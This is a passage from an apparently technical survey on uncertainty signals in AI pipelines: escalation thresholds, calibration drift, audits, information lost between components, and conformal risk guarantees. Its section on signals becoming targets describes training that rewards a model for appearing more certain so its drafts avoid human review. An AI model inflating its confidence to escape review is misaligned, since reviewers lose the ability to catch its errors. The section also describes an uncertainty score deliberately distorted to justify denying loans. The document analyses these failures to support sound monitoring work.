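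Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SHIFT-JEV*, using small language models that choose from a list of options. They set most thresholds with a statistical test intended to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%. They then changed the data in nine ways, such as switching to banking requests with 77 possible intents or adding a near-duplicate option. The nine changes and three training runs gave 27 tests for each model.

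| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: share answered, error rate, tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: share answered, error rate, tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43.4%, 16.0%, 15 of 27 | 55.5%, 7.7%, 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score | 37.9%, 6.4%, 5 of 27 | 55.8%, 4.8%, 3 of 27 |
| Conformal set with one option left | 53.6%, 24.5%, 14 of 27 | 73.8%, 12.1%, 9 of 27 |

The learned score also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, which may be why its threshold transferred better between tasks. The conformal sets did badly partly because their guarantee doesn't cover the error rate among answered questions. The 27 tests reuse the same questions, so the counts are only a rough guide.

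On two of the changed datasets, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers. Raising the threshold would help little there, because the confidence score no longer separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

### When the model changes but the threshold doesn't

As the first section showed, a model update can disrupt a controller without changing how the score ranks drafts. Suppose the policy assistant writes 1,000 drafts a week, of which 800 have an error probability of 0.01, 100 have 0.20 and 100 have 0.35. The controller escalates a draft when its reported error probability exceeds 0.25. This threshold is right while the reports are accurate, because a review has an expected loss of 2.5, as in the previous section. The table shows what happens if an update changes only the reported probabilities, either multiplying them all by 1.5 or halving them.

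| | Accurate reports | Reports multiplied by 1.5 | Reports halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error probabilities | 0.01, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.015, 0.30, 0.525 | 0.005, 0.10, 0.175 |
| Drafts escalated | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Error rate among drafts sent | 3.1% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Average loss | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The AUROC is the same in all three columns, but one update doubles the reviewer's work and the other doubles the error rate among the drafts that go out. A new threshold would restore the original decisions, as with the shrunken probabilities in the second section.

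A team that controls its own updates can catch this before it does harm by running the new model on a stored set of marked questions and comparing its scores with the old model's. This is harder with a hosted model if the provider changes it without notice.

Resetting the threshold after an update doesn't guarantee the intended error rate either. Saeed and colleagues trained their smaller model on new tasks, then set a new threshold for the original tasks. In the one run they report, 11.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, above the target of 10%.

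### When the costs or the reviewer change

Suppose an experienced reviewer who gets 5% of drafts wrong leaves, and the replacement gets 20% wrong. The expected loss from a review is now 4.0, so the threshold should rise from 0.25 to 0.40. If it stays at 0.25, the average loss in the example is 0.68, higher than the 0.63 from sending every draft unreviewed. Checks on the model would not reveal the problem, because the model, its calibration, the share of drafts escalated and the error rate among sent drafts have not changed.

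A fall in the price of calling the large model is just as hard to notice. A controller that still uses the old threshold makes too few calls. Nothing visibly goes wrong, but the organisation misses the savings.

### When the signal becomes a target

A score can stop being informative when a system selects outputs to improve it, even without any training. Suppose the small model always answers 80% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Correct drafts pass the confidence threshold 70% of the time, and wrong drafts pass 10% of the time. With one draft per question, the controller sends 58% of drafts, and 3.4% of those are wrong.

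To reduce escalations, a developer lets the assistant write up to ten drafts and send the first that passes. Almost all the questions it can answer correctly now get an answer, but so do 65% of those it can't (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The share of questions answered rises to 93%, and the error rate among the answers to 14%. The developer sees far fewer escalations and may take this for an improvement.

Training can also make an uncertainty measure stop suiting a decision if it rewards the model for drafts that avoid review. The model can earn that reward by being right more often or by appearing more certain, and training reinforces both. In a 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a learned quality score. The score kept rising, but quality as judged by a larger model, which stood in for people, rose at first and then fell. The score measured quality rather than uncertainty,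 but the same mechanism applies to both.

Someone may also distort a model's uncertainty deliberately. In experiments, *Confidential Guardian* (2025) made a credit model uncertain about loans of more than $20,000, or about loans with interest rates below 6%. A lender could turn those applicants away and blame the model's uncertainty. The distortion leaves the model less confident than its accuracy justifies, so an auditor can look for that gap. The paper suggests checking for it on data from several periods and subpopulations.

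### When outcomes are known only for some cases

To recalibrate the scores, an organisation needs to know which drafts were wrong, but it usually finds out about only some of them. Suppose staff complain about one wrong answer in four, and the team counts every other answer as right. In the example with accurate reports, 28 of the 900 drafts sent each week are wrong, but the team hears about only 7 of them. Drafts with an error probability of 0.20 appear to be wrong only 5% of the time, so the team divides the scores by four.

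The measure now gives 0.09 for drafts whose true error probability is 0.35, so the controller sends them all. Wrong answers rise to 63 a week. The team learns of 16, an apparent error rate of 1.6%, well below the 3.1% it originally expected. Escalations have stopped, so the reviewer no longer sees the drafts that would have exposed the mistake.

Relying only on reviewed drafts causes the opposite error. In the example, 35% of reviewed drafts are wrong, compared with 6.3% of all drafts. Lenders face a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

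A random audit avoids the bias, because each case has a known chance of being checked and the team can weight the results accordingly:

estimated errors = Σ (1 / probability of checking the case), summed over the errors found.

The reviewer checks all 100 escalated drafts, so each of the 35 errors found counts once. If an audit draws 40 of the 900 sent drafts, each error it finds counts as 22.5 errors. The estimated total for the week is then 57.5 errors if the audit finds one and 80 if it finds two, while the true total is 63. The estimate is right on average only if every case has some chance of selection. If the team exempts confidential questions from the audit, no weighting can recover the error rate for those questions.

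### What each check detects, and how late

| Change | Share of drafts escalated | Random audit of sent drafts | Check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | Within days, if the scores respond | After weeks | Immediately, if the questions look different |
| New right answers to old questions | Not detected | After weeks | Not detected |
| Model updated, threshold kept | Within a day, if the scores move much | After weeks | Not detected |
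| Costs or reviewer changed | Not detected | Not detected; needs a price check and second readings of reviewed drafts | Not detected |
| Signal optimised | Quickly, but may look like progress | After weeks | Not detected |
| Outcomes known for some cases only | Shows a resulting change in escalations, but not the cause | Supplies the missing outcomes over weeks | Not detected |

Monitoring the share of drafts escalated is fast because it needs no labels. The controller in the example normally escalates about 20 of its 200 drafts a day. A day with 40 escalations, or none, would be very unlikely unless something had changed. But the change may be harmless, since a controller should escalate more drafts when the questions are harder.

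An audit measures the error rate directly but takes much longer. With 40 audited drafts a week, as in the previous section, the team needs about 250 drafts for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.1% to 6.3%, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes six weeks, during which about 210 more wrong drafts go out unreviewed than before the update. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In one of Priye and colleagues' simulations, a monitor detected a slight change in the right answers within 2,000 cases only 11.3% of the time.

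The changes that are easiest to detect aren't always the harmful ones. Saeed and colleagues found that a test on the counts of predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of labels. Detectors based on confidence or on the text missed these changes. But the changes didn't reduce accuracy in the experiments. The greatest damage came from unfamiliar tasks with many options.

### Recalibration on recent data

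Rescaling a score can't fix its ranking (see the third section), and film recommendations show how a ranking can go wrong. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a system that predicts users' film ratings and withholds its least confident predictions. The system measured confidence by the number of past ratings available for the user or the film. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the remaining predictions, in rating points.

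| Test and confidence measure | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, rating counts | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Rating counts worked as a measure of uncertainty for new users, where the uncertainty came from missing data. They failed on later ratings because a user with a long history may have changed tastes, which the count doesn't show. A predictor trained to flag unusually large errors also got worse on the later ratings, with its AUROC falling from 0.71 to 0.62.

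Doku then split the later ratings into four blocks and reset the thresholds for each block using the one before. With 15% of predictions withheld, the error in each of the last three blocks was within 0.001 of the error with the old thresholds. Doku reports that recalibration made results slightly worse on average, but the whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier data to recalibrate on. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the same predictions are withheld whenever the share withheld and the ranking both stay fixed. The test therefore doesn't show that recalibration is useless after a model update like the one in the example. It was also an offline test on a single dataset.

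Recalibration also needs enough recent labels. According to Priye and colleagues, if 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a team needs labels for 179 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of certifying that the error rate is below 10%. At 40 audited drafts a week, that takes more than four weeks, and by then the data may have changed again. Certifying fifty groups of users separately takes 450 labels per group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, it takes 13,407 per group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends using confidence bounds to set cautious thresholds when data are limited. The system then answers fewer questions.

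### Falling back when inputs leave the tested range

A system can also switch to a simpler method when an input looks unlike anything in its tests. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, tried this on three computer-management tasks, including predicting how much memory bandwidth a server would use. Six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on familiar server types, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of predictions, was also badly wrong on Amber (48%), but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second, so a designer could discard the prediction and run a slower simulation.

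The network's uncertainty wasn't high for every new server type. When Gohil and colleagues trained it on only two types, its uncertainty stayed below 4 on two similar new ones, where its errors were about 12%. But Amber was the only clearly different type, so there is only one successful detection, which isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

Another task was allocating processors to a social-network application. An existing model, Sinan, almost never missed its response-time targets with up to 150 simulated users. Higher loads exceeded anything in its training data, and with 450 users Sinan missed the targets more than 22% of the time. Gohil and colleagues added conformal prediction intervals and switched to a simple rule based on processor use whenever the interval was wider than 15% of the prediction. This reduced missed targets by 2% to 11%, with similar processor use. The rule ran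 alongside the model, so its allocation was ready without delay.

For storage requests, the system had only microseconds to decide, so it measured each request's distance from the centre of the training data. If the distance exceeded the 90th percentile of the training distances, it sent the request to two disks and used the first response. This affected 5.2% of requests and cut the average delay by 12%. Some of that gain may come simply from using two disks, because none of the comparisons duplicated the same share of requests at random.

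Distance worked much less well for language models. Saeed and colleagues found that a risk score based only on a question's distance from familiar text detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50, no better than chance, for the other. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and some familiar-looking ones got confident wrong answers. Using distance to choose between thresholds also made little difference.

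A fallback must be able to cope when many inputs become unfamiliar at once, which Waymo's remote staff couldn't do during the power cut. The policy assistant's reviewer has time for only 50 drafts a day, so after a large change in the travel rules, the assistant would need a fallback that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as declining to answer and linking to the new document.

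## What is lost when an uncertainty signal passes between components?

A score can also stop suiting a decision within a single run, even if the questions, model and costs stay the same. This happens when one component passes the score, or the output it describes, to another. The receiving component may no longer be able to distinguish certain cases, or its developers may misinterpret the score.

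### One question, four stages

Xia and colleagues trace their laptop question, introduced in the first section, through the assistant. The search step finds passages about the thresholds for employees but little about contractors. The trace has no numbers, so the values below are illustrative.

| Stage | Value | What the value is about | What reads it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Coverage of 0.60 | Whether the passages address the whole question | Workflow code | Search again or start drafting |
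| Drafting | Confidence of 0.90 | Whether the draft is right, given those passages | Controller | Decline now or have the draft checked |
| Verification | Score of 0.93 | Whether the passages support the draft | Escalation gate | Send the draft or hold it for the reviewer |
| Escalation gate | "Send" | The draft's release | Code that delivers the answer | Show the answer to the staff member |

The workflow code searches again, gets the same coverage and starts drafting. No later step uses the figure of 0.60. The verifier then gives the draft a high score because the draft agrees with the passages, which are about employees.

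The verifier's score may even be well calibrated. Suppose 93% of the drafts with this score are right. Of all the drafts with this score, 90% had full coverage, and 3% of those are wrong. The other 10% had low coverage, and 40% of those are wrong. A gate that receives only the score sends every draft, for an average loss of 0.67. If it also received the coverage, it would hold the low-coverage drafts for the reviewer, at a loss of 2.5 each, and the average loss would fall to 0.52. The regret of 0.15 per draft arises because the gate doesn't receive the coverage, which the system had already computed.

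### Six things to record about a signal

Xia and colleagues describe a signal in use by specifying six fields, ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩. The table shows these fields for the verifier's score when it reaches the gate.

| Field | Meaning | Verifier's score at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| s | The value itself | 0.93 |
| o | Its object, meaning what the uncertainty is about | The draft |
| d | Its role, one of the five decision roles in the first section | Runtime control |
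| r | Where it is available | The workflow's stored state |
| a | Whose uncertainty it expresses | The verifier's |
| c | Who or what consumes it | The gate |

An uncertainty signal can describe an output such as a draft, the information needed to go ahead, or the conditions under which the whole system operates. The signal can be inside the model, in the system's stored state, on a person's screen or in a lasting record such as an audit report. Its location limits who can use it. For example, a reviewer can't use a coverage figure that stays in the workflow code.

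When the controller receives the model's internal confidence in a draft, only the location and the consumer change; the signal is still the model's confidence in that draft. But if the system then warns the staff member that the policy coverage looks incomplete, every field changes. The warning concerns missing information rather than the draft, it expresses the system's uncertainty rather than the model's, and a person uses it to decide how far to rely on the answer. If an audit record collects many such cases, the uncertainty is then about whether the assistant is fit to handle contractor questions at all.

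These changes are harmless if they are reported to the recipient. The survey's three failures occur when nobody notices that a field has changed or no longer fits its use.

### Semantic drift, object drift and role mismatch

Semantic drift occurs when a number loses its original meaning after a component converts it or passes it on. Suppose the verifier finds support for nine of a draft's ten claims and reports 0.90. The score still refers to the same draft, but the gate treats this share of claims as a 90% chance that the answer is right and sends the draft. If the unsupported claim is the ruling itself, the answer may well be wrong.

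In object drift, a component uses uncertainty about one thing as if it were about another. For example, the search step might give the employee passage a relevance of 0.95, and a later component might use that figure as confidence in the answer about the contractor. A manager could make the same mistake about the assistant as a whole by citing a month of high verifier scores as evidence that it is safe to use. Those scores apply to individual drafts and don't cover questions that nobody asked that month.

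Role mismatch can occur even when the meaning and the object stay the same. Suppose a developer introduces the coverage figure to list the week's weakest searches, and a colleague later lets the assistant send any draft with coverage of at least 0.50. A useful order was enough for the list, but the gate requires an error rate below 25% among the drafts just above 0.50, and nobody has measured that rate. Xia and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system treats adequate coverage as sufficient reason to proceed.

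Testing calibration where a component produces the signal would miss all three failures. The verifier's 0.90 is an accurate share of claims, and the passage is relevant. A developer has to test the number where the controller uses it, against the outcome that matters for that decision.

The same test can show whether rescaling the score, as in the second section, would be enough. If drafts with nine supported claims in ten are right 70% of the time, the developer can map 0.90 to 0.70 and keep using the score. But no mapping can separate drafts that share a score, such as one where the ruling is unsupported and one where a detail is.

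The survey is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of these failures occurs.

### How a near-tie becomes a definite query

Sometimes a component passes on only its choice, with no uncertainty signal. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system chooses among three search queries. In one case, the system assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another, it assigns 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It picks the same query both times, so the search tool receives identical text for a clear preference and for a near-tie.

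The same can happen with a plan, an argument in a tool call or a field in a form. If the policy assistant enters "employee" as the requester's type, the field looks equally valid whether the model's confidence was high or low. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain choice takes on a form that later components treat as reliable. In one of their examples, a search finds that two people composed a film's soundtrack, but the summary names only one. A later step that looks up the composer's birthplace receives no indication that there were two composers.

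A later component can estimate the uncertainty again, but any estimate based only on the query must be the same in both cases. Other evidence, such as poor search results or an ambiguous original question, may help, but it may not show how close the other two queries came.

Shi and colleagues propose sending some of the model's internal state along with its output, which they call latent uncertainty. They describe three ways to do it:

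- A probe can reduce the internal state to a risk score.
- The system can encode the state as a few vectors and add them to the next model's input.
- The next model can receive part of the first model's activations directly.

Shi and colleagues tested how much information about a model's uncertainty reaches later components. They gave a small model, Qwen-1.5B, questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. For each question, the model completed 20 runs of writing a search query, reading the web results and answering. The researchers used the semantic entropy of the answers to label each question as high or low uncertainty, then tried to predict the label from what a later component might receive.

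| What the later component receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracies look less impressive given the mix of labels. In the paper's analysis of 600 questions, 77% to 82% counted as high uncertainty, depending on the difficulty level. If the test questions had a similar mix, always predicting "high" would be right about 79% of the time, and only the accuracy from the internal state is clearly higher than that.

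The experiment also doesn't show that a single number is too little to pass on. The label comes from semantic entropy, which is a single number, so a component that received that number would predict the label perfectly. The predictor that uses the internal state also reduces that state to one score, which the first model could send instead. The result is better evidence that this particular uncertainty score was poor and that a probe could produce a better one.

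The test measures whether a component can recover how much the model's answers vary. As the fourth section showed, that variation doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues report that later models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. That alone doesn't show that they made better decisions, because a signal that always indicated high uncertainty would have the same effect.

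Passing internal states also has practical limits, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The developer needs access to the first model's internals and a second model that can use them. A human reviewer can't read a vector of activations and would still need a summary in words.

### Why step confidences don't multiply

A system that works in several steps often has a confidence for each step and needs one for the whole task. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong result, even when each is perfectly calibrated and the task succeeds only if every step does.

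Suppose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each has a success probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

For two steps, the exact relation is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(Y₁, Y₂),

where Y is 1 if a step succeeds and 0 if it fails. The covariance is positive when the steps tend to fail together and negative when they tend to fail on different tasks. The individual confidences give no information about it.

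The difference can change a decision. Suppose the policy assistant handles purchase requests in six steps, each right 95% of the time. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.735, so the estimated error probability is 0.265. The controller declines because this is above its threshold of 0.25. The table shows the losses on 100 requests for three patterns of errors.

| Pattern of errors | Requests with an error | Loss from sending all 100 | Loss from declining all 100 |
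|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps fail on the same requests | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Steps fail independently | 26.5 | 265 | 250 |
| No two steps fail on the same request | 30 | 300 | 250 |

The first pattern could arise if every step reads the same policy document and the document is outdated for 5% of requests. The controller then declines 95 requests it would have handled correctly, and the total loss is five times what it needed to be. When each step is usually right, the product is close to the worst case, so it can greatly overstate the risk of the whole task but can understate it only slightly.

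Multiplying the confidences does work if each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the first coin example, that gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. But a model's confidence is usually based on the outputs of earlier steps, without confirmation that those outputs are correct.

Using the product also means assuming that one failed step ruins the task. An agent that notices a failed search and tries again may still finish correctly. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a reliability estimate with the final outcome of the task, separately at each point in the run. If an agent reports 0.80 at every step, but the true success rate is 0.90 for runs at an early step and 0.70 for runs at a late one, the pooled figures can look perfectly calibrated. The controller would rely too heavily on the late estimates, when there may be little time left to step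 in.

Lin and colleagues studied recorded runs of four models, with up to 50 steps per task. They found that errors in different steps were related, and that pooling the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A developer should therefore include that baseline in any test, because it requires no uncertainty measure.

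More elaborate ways of combining step scores haven't clearly helped either. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested rules based on SAUP, an earlier method that gives more weight to steps in riskier situations. The score for a run with N steps was

U = √[(1/N) Σ (WₙUₙ)²],

where Uₙ is the average negative log-probability per token of the action at step n, and Wₙ is its weight. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, supplied the weights. The weighted score beat the unweighted one in 7 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give. The recorded runs lacked the labels and the separate reasoning text that SAUP uses, so the paper doesn't treat this as a verdict on the original method.

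### How much detail should a component pass on?

In *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, Walsh (2026) simulated the choice between passing on more detail and passing on less. A controller had to identify a hidden state, 0 or 1, from two noisy readings, one of which varied in quality. It could commit to an answer, accept a penalty to get a third, more reliable reading, or abstain. Errors carried a larger penalty in some periods than in others.

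Three yes/no flags recorded whether the evidence only narrowly favoured one answer, whether the two readings conflicted, and whether there was a sign of poor quality. Walsh compared three fixed levels of detail, in which the controller received no flags, one bit that marked the case as suspicious, or all three flags. Two adaptive controllers changed the level of detail with the stakes, one immediately and one with a delay. Every controller learned from experience which action worked best for each combination it could distinguish.

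| Controller | Total utility (mean ± standard deviation over 10 runs) | Accuracy when it committed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, immediate | 17,467 ± 1,231 | 86.0% |
| Adaptive, delayed | 17,017 ± 1,420 | 85.7% |
| Always three flags | 16,176 ± 969 | 87.3% |
| Always one bit | 16,016 ± 1,262 | 85.2% |
| No flags | 14,858 ± 1,720 | 83.9% |

The controller with all three flags was the most accurate but not the most successful, because Walsh penalized it for the extra detail and it learned more slowly with its experience spread over more combinations. The immediate adaptive controller kept only slightly more detail on average than the one-bit controller but earned 9% more.

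Some of these differences are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the immediate controller's lead over the best fixed one is about 2.6 standard errors, but its lead over the delayed one is less than one standard error. The ranking also depends on the penalty for detail, and a lower penalty would favour the controller with three flags. Walsh told the adaptive controllers what the stakes were, so the simulation doesn't show that a system could learn when it needs more detail. The simulation also didn't involve a language model.

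Walsh calls the retained detail sufficient if using it instead of the full evidence reduces expected utility by at most a stated amount. This definition has the same form as the definition of adequacy in the second section, and it doesn't imply that either a single number or a richer signal is better in general.

Any component can store a single number and compare it with a threshold, and a developer can test it with relatively few marked drafts. For example, with 400 drafts and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. Splitting the same drafts evenly among the eight combinations of three flags leaves 50 in each, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. That is too large to tell whether a group's error rate is above or below a 25% threshold.

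If the controller only chooses between sending and declining, an accurate error probability based on all the available evidence is enough. In the opening example, a verifier that took coverage into account would give the gate an error probability of 0.03 for some drafts and 0.40 for others. So a developer can sometimes fix a loss between components by computing a more accurate probability earlier, without changing the interface.

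Richer signals are useful when one number can't determine the next step:

- **Intervals** can show that the evidence doesn't settle the decision. In the six-step example, the step confidences alone imply only that the task's success probability is between 0.70 and 0.95. The controller needs at least 0.75 to send, so it has a reason to check whether the errors have a common cause. If it can't check, it still needs a rule for choosing within the interval.
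- **Sets** can show which alternatives remain. If the set contains "permitted for employees" and "forbidden for contractors", the controller knows which question to ask. A confidence of 0.70 doesn't supply that question.
- **Structured fields** can separate causes that call for different steps. Low coverage calls for another search, while a conflict between two documents may call for a refusal.

Xia and colleagues observe that more detailed uncertainty signals are harder to pass on, because the receiving component must be able to interpret them. If it accepts only one number, the extra detail is lost. An average over a draft's claims, for example, can hide one doubtful claim, just as an average over tokens can hide one doubtful word. Xia and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, therefore want uncertainty to be part of the contract between components.

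An extra field, like the reply to a clarifying question, is worth only as much as it improves decisions. In the opening example, the coverage field raises the value of the gate's decisions by 0.15 per draft, so it is worth including if storing and testing it takes away less than that. A field that never changes the next step may still be worth logging to help people investigate wrong answers.

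## How can the required adequacy be written into a component interface?

An extra interface field helps only if the developers on both sides agree on what it means and how accurate it must be. Engineers often write such agreements as contracts between components. For the policy assistant, a contract would state what the verifier guarantees about its score and when the escalation gate may rely on it.

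### Deriving a component's requirement from the system's

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component must guarantee about its behaviour whenever certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) use such contracts to derive what an earlier component's uncertainty measure has to achieve, given a requirement on the whole system and data on how the later components behave.

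The system requirement is

P(C > c) < α,

where C is the cost of the system's final output, c is the highest acceptable cost and α is the largest acceptable share of failures. They then sort cases by the type of situation, z, and by a label l that describes how the uncertainty value relates to the actual error. By the law of total probability, the requirement becomes

Σ_z Σ_l P(C > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α.

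The first factor describes how well the later components handle each combination, and the last describes how often each situation occurs. Once a developer has estimated both, the inequality limits the middle factor, P(l | z), and this limit is the requirement on the uncertainty measure.

Suppose that, for the policy assistant, a failure means that a wrong answer reaches a staff member. The signal agrees with the draft if it is low for a right draft or high for a wrong one. The failure rate is 0.02 when they agree, because the reviewer misses some errors, and 0.30 when they disagree. If α is 0.05 and d is the share of cases with disagreement, the condition is

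0.02(1 − d) + 0.30d < 0.05,

so disagreement must stay below 10.7%. If a final check before delivery cuts the failure rate under disagreement from 0.30 to 0.10, the limit rises to 37.5%. The acceptable quality of the measure therefore depends on the component that uses it.

The label l has to capture what the later components are sensitive to. In the example, disagreement covers both wrong drafts that the gate sends and right drafts that it holds unnecessarily. Only the first kind causes failures, so the 0.30 means that 30% of disagreements are of that kind. A new measure might disagree with the draft in only 8% of cases, but always by giving a wrong draft a low score. It would meet the 10.7% limit, but without the final check the failure rate would be 9.8%, almost twice what the system allows. Giving the two kinds of disagreement separate labels would prevent this.

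The mix of situations matters for a similar reason. Suppose 90% of questions concern employees and have a failure rate of 3.4%, while the other 10% concern contractors and have a rate of 16.5%. The overall rate is 4.7%, so the system meets its requirement although contractors get far worse service. If the share of contractor questions doubles, the overall rate rises to 6.0% and the system no longer meets the requirement, even though no component has changed. A contract should therefore state the expected mix as an assumption, and may need a separate limit for contractors.

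### The driving and runway studies

Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to driving software, using 12,452 data points from recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore. One component predicted the path of the nearest road user, a planner chose a route and a controller refined it. The label l combined the uncertainty value with whether the prediction error was below a threshold, and z recorded whether that road user was within 5 metres.

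They tested two planners that use the uncertainty value. The agent-avoiding planner puts more weight on avoiding collisions as uncertainty rises, so high values led to fewer failures on a safety cost, which measures distance from other road users. High values also led to more failures on an overall driving cost, which also includes reaching the goal and staying in lane. The lane-keeping planner gives more priority to staying near the centre of the lane, and in most conditions it did best at a value of about 0.5. Frequent high values can therefore be acceptable or harmful, depending on the planner and cost function.

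A second analysis compared two uncertainty measures taken from the same predictor. The first measure is the spread around the most likely path, and the second is how evenly the predictor divides probability among alternative paths. The table shows average costs, multiplied by 100, relative to a system that knows the other road user's future path, so lower values are better.

| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
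|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Agent-avoiding | Spread around one path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Agent-avoiding | Division among paths | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Lane-keeping | Spread around one path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Lane-keeping | Division among paths | −0.19 | 8.28 |

With the agent-avoiding planner, the first measure gives better driving overall and the second gives greater safety. A developer who evaluated the predictor alone could not have chosen between them. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, so the small differences may be due to chance.

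The runway study used a system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector finds objects in camera images and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker links the detections of one object into a track and uses their scores to estimate whether the object is there. Here, l was the calibration error of the detector's scores over one track, and a failure was an estimate more than 0.4 away from the truth. The data came from 12 landing conditions, each lasting a few minutes.

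Of the three trackers, the simplest used each detector score on its own, and its failure rate rose most steeply as the calibration error grew. The other two used the mean and variance of recent scores, one through a regression and the other through stored histograms, and miscalibration harmed them less. Improving the tracker can therefore be an alternative to recalibrating the detector.

When Deglurkar and colleagues brightened or darkened the images, the three trackers that used confidence scores were better at keeping the error in an object's position within its limit, but worse at limiting missed objects. They kept the average rate of missed objects within its limit over 22% to 82% of the tested range, compared with 93% for a tracker that ignored the scores. That tracker never kept the position error within its limit.

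The derived condition's accuracy depends on its estimates. If the failure rate of 0.30 came from 6 failures in 20 cases, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.54, and the limit on disagreement could be anywhere from 6% to 30%. Deglurkar and colleagues leave accounting for such errors to future work. Twelve landings are also a small sample, however many tracks each one provides, because tracks from the same landing share light and weather. The method treats each pass through the system as separate, so it doesn't cover an agent whose earlier actions change later uncertainty values.

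### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Where a contract limits an error rate, a developer can choose the threshold with a method that guarantees the limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) guarantees an expected loss of at most α under three main conditions. The loss must have an upper bound, it must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the past and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

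(total loss on n past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the organisation wants at most 4% of all questions to receive a wrong answer and has 499 marked past questions, the controller may send wrong answers to at most 19 of them, because (19 + 1)/500 is 4%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation averages over both the past cases and the new one. If many organisations each set a threshold using their own 499 questions, their average error rate would be at most 4%, but nearly half of them could have a true rate above 4%, and about one in twenty a rate above 5.5%. An organisation that will keep one threshold for months may want a guarantee about that threshold.

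The method also doesn't apply directly to selective risk, because a stricter threshold may withhold right drafts and keep a confident error, which raises the error rate among the drafts sent. According to Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, the standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly. He bases a new guarantee on stability. Let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the chosen threshold moves when the developer leaves out one case. For α below ½, his result implies

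P(sent and wrong) ≤ α × coverage + 2(1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1).

With 999 past questions, α at 0.05 and an average K of 5, the last term is 0.0095. At 80% coverage, the error rate among sent drafts is at most 6.2%, so a developer who needs at most 5% has to set α below 0.05. The corollary in the paper omits the division by coverage, but the derivation requires it. K tends to be small when the measure ranks drafts well. Developers have to estimate K by resampling, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

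*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an older remedy, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at any stricter one. This remedy does not work for selective risk in Angelopoulos's form, where each correct draft that the controller sends offsets some of the errors. A stricter threshold would have withheld that draft, so the replacement removes the offset, and the controller would have to decline everything.

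Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives a guarantee about the chosen threshold itself. A threshold passes if the developer can use past cases to reject the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. One version starts at the strictest threshold, moves to more permissive ones until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed.

| Method | Guarantee | Sampling assumption |
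|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss is at most α, averaged over sets of past cases | Past and new cases are exchangeable |
| Angelopoulos's extension | The same kind of average, with an allowance for instability | Past and new cases are exchangeable |
| Learn then Test | With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the threshold's own expected loss is at most α | Past cases are independent draws from the population that the system will meet |

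None of these guarantees limits the number of refusals. A component with a poor uncertainty measure can satisfy them by refusing almost everything, so the contract also needs a minimum coverage or a maximum regret.

### Uncertainty wrappers

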